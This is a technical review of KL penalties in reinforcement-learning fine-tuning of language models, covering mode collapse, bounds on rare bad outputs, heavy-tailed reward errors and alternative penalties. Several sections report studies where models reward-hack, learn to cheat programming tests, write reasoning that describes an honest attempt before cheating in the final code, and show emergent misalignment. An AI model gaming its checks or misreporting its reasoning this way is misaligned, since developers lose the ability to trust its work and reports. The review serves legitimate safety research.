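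When two responses differ in reward, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds between them by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward. At β = 0.001, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e^100, or about 10^43. Even a gap of 0.01, which could easily be noise in a reward model, multiplies them by 22,000. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every response the reference model can give keeps some probability. This is true of the exact optimum, but a response with a probability of 10^−43 would almost never be sampled.

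β does decide between a common answer and a rarer, better one. The two are equally likely in the optimum when

β = (difference in reward) / (difference in log-probability under the reference)

GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a choice between a common answer, with reward 0.75 and reference log-probability −4.05, and a better one, with reward 1 and reference log-probability −5.95. According to the formula, the two are equally likely at β ≈ 0.13. In the simulation, the common answer was more likely at β = 0.15 and the better one at β = 0.1.

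Small differences in reliability can also favour one strategy for solving a problem over another. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) treats the policy as choosing among strategies, each with its own average reward, and gives a lower bound on the probability of choosing the best one. Suppose the reference policy uses a strategy with a 95% success rate 10% of the time, and one with a 90% success rate the rest of the time. At β = 0.01, the better strategy gets at least 94% of the probability.

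This near-total concentration on the better strategy depends on the policy being unable to tell good attempts from bad ones within a strategy. If it could select individual responses freely, it would keep the correct ones from both strategies, and the better strategy's share would rise only from 10% to 10.5%. The same β can therefore produce near-total concentration or almost none, depending on what the policy can distinguish.

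### Whether collapse comes from the objective or from training

GX-Chen and colleagues attribute collapse to the objective itself, and the abstract of the 2026 version adds that this holds "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". One of their experiments suggests that the path of training matters too. They rewarded a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for answering either "1" or "2" in the right format. Across several values of β and several seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one of the two answers. Most settled on "1", which the original model preferred, but not all. The tilted optimum gives "1" a higher probability than "2" at every β, so a run that settled on "2" was not near the optimum for any β.

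Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how training can produce this. When a policy has one adjustable logit per outcome and follows the exact gradient of expected reward, the log-odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the current average. If two answers are equally good, the likelier one gets the larger push, because the policy produces it more often.

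Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and one wrong answer with probability 0.5. The odds between the correct answers start at 1.5 to 1. Under these dynamics, they reach 4.8 to 1 by the time the failure rate has fallen to 1%, and about 13 to 1 at 0.1%. With sampled responses, the less likely answer can also get ahead early by chance, which would explain a run that settles on "2".

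Researchers disagree on whether a KL penalty stops this. Sinha and colleagues write that their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation, but that can be true only of the reward's contribution, since a KL penalty adds another term to the gradient. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) analyse a case with several equally good options and one bad one. They prove that training without a KL penalty ends with a single good option. With a penalty, a policy that converges keeps the good options in their original proportions.

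At a low β, though, the penalty only weakly pushes a policy back toward those proportions. Dymetman shows that the objective values of two policies that are always correct differ only by β times the difference in their KL. In the example with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, always giving the likelier answer has a KL 0.51 nats higher than keeping both in proportion. At β = 0.001, that difference is equivalent to 0.0005 of reward, which training noise could easily outweigh. Both explanations of collapse can therefore be right. The objective never favours more diversity than the reference had, and at a low β it barely penalises losing that diversity.

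An entropy bonus doesn't reliably prevent this loss. Sinha and colleagues tested GRPO with an entropy bonus on a grid with four equally good regions, and the policy still settled on one. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the group, the policy covered all four.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward so that the optimum itself is diverse. For each response above a quality threshold, they add β times the log of the ratio between a chosen good response's probability under the reference and the response's own. This exactly cancels differences in reference probability among equally good answers. In the "1" or "2" task, many runs then gave the two answers almost equally often. On open-ended questions, a version of the method averaged 4.62 distinct answers, compared with 3.96 for GRPO, and scored higher on a reward model not used in its training.

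### One β, opposite results

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested directly whether a higher β preserves diversity. They built tasks with many correct answers and a program that identifies which one a model has given. Diversity is the probability that two correct responses to the same prompt use different solutions. In October 2026 they reported a sweep of six β values from 0.001 to 0.3 on a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with Dr. GRPO.

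The results at β = 0.3 depended heavily on the task. PantryPlan asks for a set of ingredients that meets nutritional targets, and MathIR asks for a sequence of algebraic steps that solves an equation. The table also includes the paper's own method, which has no KL penalty. This method stores one example of each correct solution the model finds and keeps training on all of them equally.

| Task | Training | Diversity | pass@8 |
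| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PantryPlan | No KL penalty | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| PantryPlan | β = 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| PantryPlan | Stored solutions | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| MathIR | No KL penalty | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| MathIR | β = 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| MathIR | Stored solutions | 0.04 | 0.82 |

On PantryPlan, the penalty preserved diversity and the model succeeded more often than without it. On MathIR, the same β more than halved the success rate and saved little diversity. (The success rates without a penalty come from only two seeds, so these comparisons are rough.)

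d'Aliberti and colleagues point to the starting model, which already had a diversity of 0.91 on PantryPlan. A KL penalty can hold on to variety only where the reference has it. The theory suggests another reason. With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum at β = 0.3 multiplies the odds of a correct response by about 28. That takes a success rate of 50% to 97%, but a rate of 0.1% only to about 3%. The same weight can therefore be harmless on a task the model often solves and crippling on one it rarely does.

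Decoding settings can restore only some of the lost variety. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 responses per problem from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July 2026. On a programming task with several hundred valid solutions per problem on average, they found between one and four. Raising the decoding temperature produced more solutions in some of their tests, but sometimes lowered accuracy. Dang and colleagues found the same trade-off in smaller models. They got better results by averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning, which raised both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k.

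## Whether a KL limit supports a safety claim

People also expect a KL penalty to keep a trained model safe, because a model that stays close to a well-behaved starting point should behave well too. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. The chosen β keeps the achieved KL small.
2. A small KL keeps bad behaviour rare.
3. The reference model is safe.

If all three premises hold, the trained model is safe. Different arguments rely on different premises. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the standard rationale for the penalty, which is that a policy trained on a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. This rationale relies on the first two premises, with reward hacking (scoring well in ways the developer did not intend) as the bad behaviour. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) states the second premise directly,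 that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the reference remain very unlikely, and then argues against the third. Proposals to treat a trained model as a conditioned version of the original predictor depend most on the third premise, since their appeal is that the original is easier to trust.

The value of β does not establish premise 1, because the learning rate, number of steps, reward scale and KL estimator also affect how far a model moves. But a developer can measure the KL directly or enforce a limit on it, so the other two premises are worth testing on the assumption that the KL is small.

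### How common a bad event can become

Sort all possible responses into two groups, those with the bad behaviour and those without it. Let q be the reference's probability of the bad group and p the trained policy's. Merging responses into groups can only lower a KL divergence, so

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ KL(π, ρ)

The largest p that satisfies this is the limit that KL places on the event. A simpler but slightly looser version is

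p ≤ [KL(π, ρ) + log 2] / log(1/q)

For an event with a reference probability of one in a million and a KL of 10 nats, the simple version gives 0.77 and the exact one 0.76. Solving the exact version for other values gives:

| KL(π, ρ), nats | q = 1 in 1,000 | q = 1 in a million | q = 1 in a billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
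| 5 | 80% | 41% | 27% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% | 52% |

A policy can reach these limits by multiplying the probability of every bad response by one factor and the probability of every other response by another. This policy is the tilted optimum for a reward given only for the bad behaviour, so training would produce it only if the reward favoured that behaviour. But a safety claim based on KL alone has to allow for this case.

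The limit on an event's probability depends on the logarithm of its probability in the reference, so making the event a thousand times rarer in the reference lowers the limit at 10 nats only from 76% to 52%. Guaranteeing that a one-in-a-million event stays below one in 1,000 requires a KL of no more than about 0.006 nats, and guaranteeing that it stays below one in 100,000 requires no more than about 0.000014 nats. By comparison, the summarisation models that Song and colleagues trained with DPO and HyPO ended between 27 and 69 nats per response from their reference.

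A small average KL can also include large changes on a few prompts. An average of 0.1 nats could mean 0.1 nats on every prompt, or 10 nats on 1% of prompts and none on the rest. The probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to 1.2% on any prompt in the first case, and to 76% on the affected prompts in the second. Averaged over all prompts, the second figure is 0.76%, which is within the 1.2% limit. But users do not choose prompts at random, and someone who finds the affected ones may see the bad behaviour most of the time. A test on 100 random prompts has a 37% chance of including none of them.

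KL also adds up over time. An agent with a KL of 0.01 nats at each step has a total KL of 10 nats after 1,000 steps, so a small KL per token or per step can still add up to a large one over a long task.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The event bound does not account for how much reward an unlikely response might earn. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) does so by writing the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and shows that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

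Suppose that, under the reference policy, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1. An error above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a billion. A policy that raises that probability to 1% and otherwise matches the reference increases the mean proxy reward by about 15, at a KL of 0.15 nats. If the policy instead raises the probability of an error above a million to one in 100,000, the gain is still about 15, but the KL is only 0.0003 nats.

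Kwa and colleagues move the threshold outwards in this way to prove that a policy can achieve any proxy reward, however high, with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. Almost all of such a policy's responses are the same as before, so average true quality does not improve. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

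The construction fails for light-tailed errors. If the error exceeds x with probability e^(−x), raising the mean error by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also give a positive result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of true quality. The factor exp(r/β) in the tilted optimum then splits into one factor for quality and one for the error, so the policy improves quality just as it would if the reward were exact. If quality has no upper limit, lowering β raises the policy's quality without limit. The result requires slightly thinner tails than they assume, because their definition of light-tailed includes the error in the last example, for which the objective has no maximum when β is 1 or less.

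They then examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the seven-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

Because random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that gave this response 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise mean reward by only about 0.02. They therefore did not find unlimited reward gains for little KL divergence in these models, although the search covered only a tiny part of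 the possible sequences.

The independence condition is more doubtful. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward eventually fell as training continued, which should not happen with independent, light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, perhaps because responses with large errors have features that people dislike.

They illustrate the danger with an error that averages zero at every level of quality. True quality follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for ordinary responses, those with quality between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. Very high scores then come mostly from ordinary responses with large positive errors. Selecting harder for reward therefore does not keep raising average quality, whereas it would if the errors were independent of quality.

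The policies described in Catastrophic Goodhart exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL both grow as optimisation continues. They also note that the problem cannot occur when the reward is bounded. A check that returns 1 or 0 is a bounded reward, but the event bound still applies to it.

### The region where the reward model works

A KL limit could also fail because it restricts the wrong responses. The penalty measures distance from the reference policy, while a reward model is reliable on responses that resemble its training data. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well the responses close to the reference policy match those the reward model scores reliably.

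Researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter gold model on human-readable preference data, used it to label 30,000 examples, and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They also trained each proxy to predict the next token in its training data, which let them separate supported responses from unsupported ones. A response is supported only if the training data support every token at its position.

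When responses generated during training were paired with ones from the initial model, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses but only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%. In ordinary training, unsupported responses became more common, and they increased sharply when gold reward began to fall.

Dai and colleagues compared several KL weights with a method that penalises unsupported tokens directly. Gold reward began to fall at smaller KL distances in the KL-penalised runs, but kept rising at larger distances with the other method. A KL limit can therefore allow responses that the reward model cannot score reliably and exclude others that it can.

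The uncertainty in a reward model's scores can vary widely between responses, even among those close to the reference. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models in the same way on the same data. On a scale from 1 to 20, the ten scores for the same response typically had a standard deviation of about 2. Part of this was a constant offset between models, which does not affect training, but the gap between two responses' scores also varied from model to model.

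They define risk as the probability that training produces a policy worse than the reference. With ordinary PPO, the risk rose as they allowed the policy to move further:

| Limit on distance | Pythia, 1.4 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 16% | 28% |
| 2 | 20% | 47% |
| 8 | 38% | 64% |

Tightening the limit clearly reduced the risk, but even the tightest limit left a substantial risk. A KL penalty penalizes two changes of equal KL equally, even if the reward model's score is much more uncertain for one than for the other.

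### When the reference is an imitation

Premise 3 can fail if the reference model already behaves badly. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) fine-tuned four models on invented documents about reward hacks. After this fine-tuning, but before any reinforcement learning, two of the models scored significantly higher on tests of misalignment. A KL penalty towards those two models would have helped preserve their misalignment.

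The penalty can also prevent training from improving on the reference. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that, near the optimum, a KL penalty forces a trade-off between return and the probability of bad outputs. The tilted optimum is unique, so any policy with fewer bad outputs than it must have a lower objective value.

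*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a flawed checker that accepts some hacks as well as correct answers. At the optimum, equally rewarded answers have the same odds relative to each other as under the reference policy, so a KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference's mix of hacks and correct answers. In one setting, training without a strong penalty had made hacks rarer than in that mix. Raising the KL weight β to 0.3 removed this benefit, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The same pull would have helped if training had otherwise made hacks more common than under the reference.

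Cohen and colleagues raise a deeper problem, which is that a language model trained to imitate people does not automatically inherit their good behaviour. Suppose a trusted person never takes some harmful action, while the imitation takes it 0.5% of the time. KL(person, imitation), the measure that training minimises, is then only 0.005 nats. But a policy that takes the action 30% of the time is only about 1 nat from the imitation, and infinitely far from the person. KL does not obey the triangle inequality, so two short distances can add up to a long one.

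Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. It considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and halves an explanation's initial weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. The argument runs as follows:

- Take any explanation that fits the person's past actions. Another explanation agrees with it until some new kind of event occurs, and then switches to seeking nearly the highest possible reward.
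- If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the second explanation starts with a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the first one's weight.
- The two make identical predictions before the event, so no amount of past data changes that ratio.
- After the event, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of its probability. A policy that follows this behaviour has a KL of at most about Δ log 2 nats from the imitator.

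The policy adds this amount to its KL divergence only once, however long it continues afterwards. More training data helps very little. With more data, the simplest events that have not yet happened become more complex to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that their complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

How serious this is depends on Δ. The extra description has to include a search for high-reward policies, which could easily take hundreds of bits. A description of 1,000 bits corresponds to a KL of about 693 nats, far more than one chat response normally uses. However, the theorem covers an agent's whole lifetime, and 10 nats per response adds up to 10,000 nats over 1,000 responses.

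The argument also assumes that near-maximal reward is dangerous and that the agent can work out how to get it. The ideal imitator is uncomputable, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a real language model.

In one experiment, researchers trained a policy to play a teacher in a conversation and rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral, an open language model, served as both the reference and the student. The researchers first used a KL penalty for each token, but once the policy found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty large enough to stop this prevented any learning. They then built a policy that could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

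The policy, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing because its silence made empty student replies more likely, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Much of the policy's KL came from the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing added little KL. With 20 nats of KL, the policy also switched to single spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into each conversation.

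GPT-3.5 judged the original model's transcripts better than the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time. With the same total KL budget, silence was about as common in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more common at 20 nats, even though the KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total KL instead of KL per token.

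They also argue that these policies were further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. If a policy always shows some behaviour and its KL from the reference is 10 nats, the reference must show that behaviour in at least one of every e^10 (about 22,000) conversations. They suggest that real teachers respond to a student with repeated silence less often than that.

This is good evidence that a policy can switch an imitation into a simple pattern that people would not follow, with only a small KL divergence. It does not test the theorem's assumption that the policies with the highest rewards are usually simple. The resulting behavior, a teacher who stays silent, is also far less serious than a catastrophe.

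### Tests against hacking and harmful generalisation

Recent experiments give mixed results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason before scoring, and used a stronger judge as the gold standard. Reward hacking was similar without a KL penalty and with KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

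Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four open models on programming problems with tests that the models could cheat. The prompts described the cheats and told the models not to use them. The researchers tried KL weights (β) of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and every model learned to cheat for most of these values. They then looked for emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of misbehaviour also behaves badly elsewhere. For the seven-billion-parameter Olmo model, the overall misalignment rate was 4.0% at β = 0 and 4.3% at β = 0.02.

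The penalty may also have made cheating harder to notice. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model trained with β = 0.02 more often wrote reasoning that described an honest attempt at the problem, then cheated in the final code. But it showed less bad behaviour in the misalignment tests than the model trained without a penalty. One possible explanation for the misleading reasoning is that reasoning makes up most of a response's tokens, so a policy can keep KL low by leaving it as the reference would have written it and changing only the code. This would be another case of concentrated KL, but the comparison covers few runs and Golechha and colleagues do not establish a cause.

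More favourable evidence comes from *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), which reports that a KL penalty suppresses the broad misalignment that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. But the paper also cites evidence that a little further training without the penalty brings the misalignment back. In its own experiments, the penalty significantly hindered learning of harmless tasks that differed from what the model was initially likely to produce.

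These studies use different models, rewards and algorithms, so the same β does not necessarily keep each model equally close to its reference model. But they show that a KL term at a normal weight does not reliably prevent reward hacking.

### What a tight limit can support

A KL limit can still be informative about average quality, which is easier to protect than the probability of a rare disaster. Suppose the error in the reward follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s over the reference's responses. Training can then raise the mean error by at most s√(2 KL(π, ρ)), and so

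gain in true quality ≥ gain in proxy reward − s√(2 KL(π, ρ))

The bound holds even if the error depends on quality. With s = 0.5, a proxy gain of 1 and a measured KL of 0.5 nats, the error can account for at most 0.5 of the gain, so true quality must have risen by at least 0.5. At 10 nats, the error could account for a gain of 2.2, so the same proxy gain would not guarantee any improvement. Guaranteeing an improvement this way requires a measured KL, a tight limit and light-tailed errors.

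KL penalties also improve quality in some practical comparisons. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts with PPO. With a KL penalty, its summaries beat human ones 40.2% of the time according to a judge model, at a KL of 9.2 nats. Without the penalty, the win rate was 7.2% and the KL was 192.6 nats. However, even a KL of 9.2 nats is too large to rule out much about rare events.

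A finite limit on KL also rules out any outcome that the reference can never produce, which limits on some other measures of distance do not. One such measure is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. Cohen and colleagues show that when this distance is limited instead, the optimal policy increases the probability of only the reward-maximising actions, even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy. If those actions are dangerous, the limit controls how often the policy takes them but gives no extra protection against actions that a trusted person would never take.

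### Chi-squared and occupancy penalties

One alternative is to penalise large increases in probability more heavily. The chi-squared divergence does this:

χ²(π, ρ) = Σ π(y)[π(y)/ρ(y) − 1]

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio between the trained and reference models, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. If an event has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model, a chi-squared limit of 1 keeps its probability under the trained model to at most about 0.1%. That limit also implies a KL of at most 0.69 nats, but a KL limit of 0.69 nats alone would allow the probability to reach 6.8%.

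Chi-squared is also large for the heavy-tailed policies described above. When the threshold moved from 1,000 to a million, the KL fell from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats, but chi-squared rose from about 100,000 to about 100 million. The gain in any reward is at most √χ² times the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy, so a chi-squared limit bounds the gain even from heavy-tailed errors, as long as their variance is finite.

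Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this kind of bound to analyse reward hacking. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation c on the reference's behaviour. If gains are measured in standard deviations of each reward under the reference, then

true gain ≥ (1/c){proxy gain − √[(1 − c²)χ²]}

With c = 0.9, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared value of 1, the true gain is at least 0.63. If c and the proxy gain stay the same, the bound no longer guarantees an improvement once chi-squared exceeds about 5.3. To use the bound, a developer must estimate c, which requires some measure of true reward on the reference's responses.

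Chi-squared divergence is hard to keep small over long responses. If each token independently contributes a divergence of 0.1, a 100-token response has a divergence of 1.1^100 − 1, or almost 14,000. A harmless change in style could exceed any limit tight enough to control rare events.

Laidlaw and colleagues also propose comparing occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. The usual KL penalty compares only the policies' choices in each state. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step can have a small KL penalty but lead to very different blood glucose levels.

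They tested several penalties in simulations where the proxy omitted something important or measured the wrong thing. The table gives the true reward, and values closer to zero are better. Glucose and traffic values are in thousands.

| Training | Glucose | Pandemic | Traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −12.3 | −2.28 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.6 | −57.38 |
| KL between choices | −73.4 | −12.2 | −1.33 |
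| KL between state-action occupancies | −48.9 | −11.7 | −1.25 |
| Chi-squared between state-action occupancies | −47.6 | −11.2 | −1.15 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −2.7 | −0.93 |

Ordinary KL penalties prevented the worst results in all three tasks but gave essentially no improvement over the reference in two of them. Occupancy penalties did better. However, the results use the penalty weight that scored best on the true reward for each method, and a developer without access to that reward could not choose the weight this way. Occupancy measures also have no simple formula in these tasks, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the divergence, which adds a source of error.

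For a single chat response, occupancy penalties are equivalent to ordinary ones. In that setting, the chi-squared penalty gave a true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for the KL penalty, 16.37 for the reference and 9.16 without a penalty. The difference between chi-squared and KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs. Occupancy penalties may matter more for agents that take many steps.

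### Changing the reward or the reference

Other methods are designed to correct the reward. Xu and colleagues make the reward model pessimistic. They repeatedly find the response it scores highest among 64 and train it to lower that score relative to the scores of the reference policy's responses, while still predicting the human preference data. A policy trained on the resulting reward without a KL penalty reached a win rate of 40.8% at a KL of 114 nats, so a large KL does not show that a policy is bad.

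But the pessimistic method's win rate is almost the same as the 40.2% that ordinary PPO reached with a KL penalty and far less drift. The difference was larger when models wrote positive film reviews, where the pessimistic method scored 98.3 and KL-penalised PPO scored 91.8. The method's theoretical guarantee also holds only relative to policies that the preference data cover, and only if the reward model can represent the true reward.

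Banerjee and colleagues instead use disagreement between reward models. Their method subtracts a baseline from each reward and divides the result by its estimated variance, so uncertain scores have less influence. For the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probability of ending up worse than the reference was 5% to 7% at every distance limit, compared with 28% to 64% for ordinary PPO. The gains were smaller for Pythia, and there was no improvement at one limit. An error shared by all the reward models would not show up as disagreement.

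Dai and colleagues use a support constraint, which gives the lowest possible value to any token that the reward model's training data do not support. It does not change the values of supported tokens as long as the policy stays within the support. This targets responses that the reward model cannot score reliably, but it does not limit how common a supported response becomes. For example, a response of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 1%, has a probability of 10^(−100), yet every token could count as supported. The method also does not correct the proxy's errors on supported responses, where it disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of pairs.

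Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference with a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the trusted person gives it. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A policy's KL from the person is then no larger than its KL from the imitator, so a limit on KL from the imitator also holds for KL from the person, as premise 3 requires.

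The imitator's probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that it requests human help. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that these requests become rare over time. However, nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator for a large language model. They suggest that an ensemble of models may be a step towards one, but are reluctant to rely on it where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

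## How to interpret and report these settings

Developers disagree about what to do when β may not have the meaning it was derived to have. Some would fix the training code so that β has that meaning again. Others treat β as a tuning parameter with no meaning outside its training recipe. Still others think developers should report and control measured quantities, such as achieved KL, and treat β as one of many settings that produce them.

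### Repair, tune or measure

Shah and colleagues make the strongest case for repairing the training code. They argue that if updates don't follow the gradient of the intended objective, training will move toward an unintended optimum, so code with an unbiased gradient should be the default. Such repairs often take little work. Shah and colleagues' appendix lists the settings to use in common libraries, and Kruzhilov's normalised DPO loss is also a small change. If repair worked fully, a developer could choose β from theory and carry it over to a new training recipe.

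Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, provide some evidence that β can keep part of its meaning. The tilted optimum for a weight of β/λ is proportional to

ρ(y) [π_β(y)/ρ(y)]^λ

If training reaches the optimum at one KL weight β, the resulting model and the reference model can be used to predict the result of training at any other weight. Liu and colleagues approximated this prediction by mixing the two models' scores for each next token. Starting with a summarisation model trained at β = 0.1, they predicted the models that training would produce at weights between 0.2 and 0.01, then trained models at those weights. A judge model compared summaries of 1,000 posts, and the predicted and retrained models had broadly similar win rates, even at weights well below 0.1.

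This result supports proportionality between the effective weight and the written one, which is weaker than the full derived meaning. The predictions would work equally well if every run's effective weight were three times the written one. Win rates are also a coarse measure. Song and Zhu measured probabilities and did not find this proportionality at low β.

One argument for choosing the KL weight β by experiment is that recipes differ in too many ways for its values to be comparable. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes two recipes, one based on DeepSeek's work and one on DAPO, that differ in the loss function, in how they average the loss and in the upper clip limit (0.2 and 0.26). A developer can set the theory aside, try several values of β and keep the one with the best final evaluation. In a 2026 lecture, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes,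 and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert gives an example from TMax, a recipe for models that use a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered reward, so the final recipe used β = 0.

KL can be measured even when β is zero. Lambert shows a run of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with no penalty, in which the logged KL rose and then fluctuated. The log shows how far the model moved, which can't be determined from the configuration. Lambert also points out that Ziegler and colleagues' controller brought runs with different seeds to the same KL budget, which made the runs comparable.

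Achieved KL can also predict how much of its earlier abilities a model forgets. According to the same lecture, Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL, measured on the new task's prompts, explained 96% of the variation in this forgetting. Most training logs record reverse KL, so developers worried about forgetting may need to measure forward KL as well.

Different findings would favour each view:

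- **Repair** would gain support if corrected code gave effective weights close to the written ones across learning rates and training lengths. The threefold gap that Song and Zhu measured counts against this, at least for short runs at a low β.
- **Tuning** would gain support if neither β nor achieved KL predicted results outside one recipe. The runs with reference resets, which had much better gold reward than their theoretical equivalents, point this way.
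- **Measurement** would gain support if models with the same achieved KL behaved alike, however they got there. Gao and colleagues' early-stopping result and the forgetting result are the best evidence for it.

The three views are compatible in practice, because a developer can fix a wrong gradient, tune β by trial and error, and still base every claim about the model on measurements.

### A slope test for β

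The derived meaning of β has a consequence that anyone with both models can check. It follows from the logarithm of the tilted optimum, which appeared earlier:

log[π(y)/ρ(y)] = r(y)/β − log Z

The log-ratio should therefore increase linearly with reward across responses to one prompt, with slope 1/β. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) states the same relation for pairs of responses.

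To run the test:

1. Sample responses to one prompt from both the reference and the trained policy.
2. Score them with the reward that training used, before any normalisation.
3. Add up each response's token log-probabilities under each model, and subtract the reference's total from the policy's.
4. Plot these log-ratios against reward and fit a line.
5. Repeat for other prompts.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. The written β is 0.05, so the predicted slope is 20. Both columns of log-ratios are relative to the response with zero reward.

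| Reward | Predicted log-ratio | Measured log-ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 20 | 4.1 |

The measured points lie close to a line with slope 4, so the effective KL weight is 1/4, five times the written value of β = 0.05. The policy looks like a tilted version of the reference, but the reward has changed it much less than the written value would imply.

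If the points do not lie near a line, the policy has not reached the tilted optimum for any β. The shape of the plot can suggest why. A wide scatter means responses became more or less likely for reasons other than their reward. A forward-KL penalty would produce a curve that gets steeper at high rewards. If the points for each prompt lie near a line but the slopes differ between prompts, the code may be dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation.

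With rewards of 0 and 1, a plot of log-ratio against reward has only two columns of points, and a line can always be drawn through their averages. The useful check is the spread within each column, because at the optimum all correct answers to a prompt have the same log-ratio. Sampling from the reference also becomes essential, because at β = 0.05 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 485 million, so samples from that policy alone would contain almost no wrong answers to compare.

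Long responses make the test noisy. If training shifts each of 1,000 tokens' log-probabilities by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total shift has a standard deviation of about 3.2 nats, nearly as much as the rise in the example. Very unlikely tokens add more noise. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that the long tail of low-probability tokens distorted a reward score based on raw log-probability differences between two models. That work compared tokens across the vocabulary, while the slope test uses only responses that one of the models produced, so the problem should be smaller.

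Song and Zhu's method is the most similar published method to this test. In its simplest form, their identity gives the slope of a line through two points, one for the average reward and log-ratio of the reference's responses and one for the policy's. This uses the data efficiently, but it gives a slope even when the individual responses are far from any line, so they checked the fit separately.

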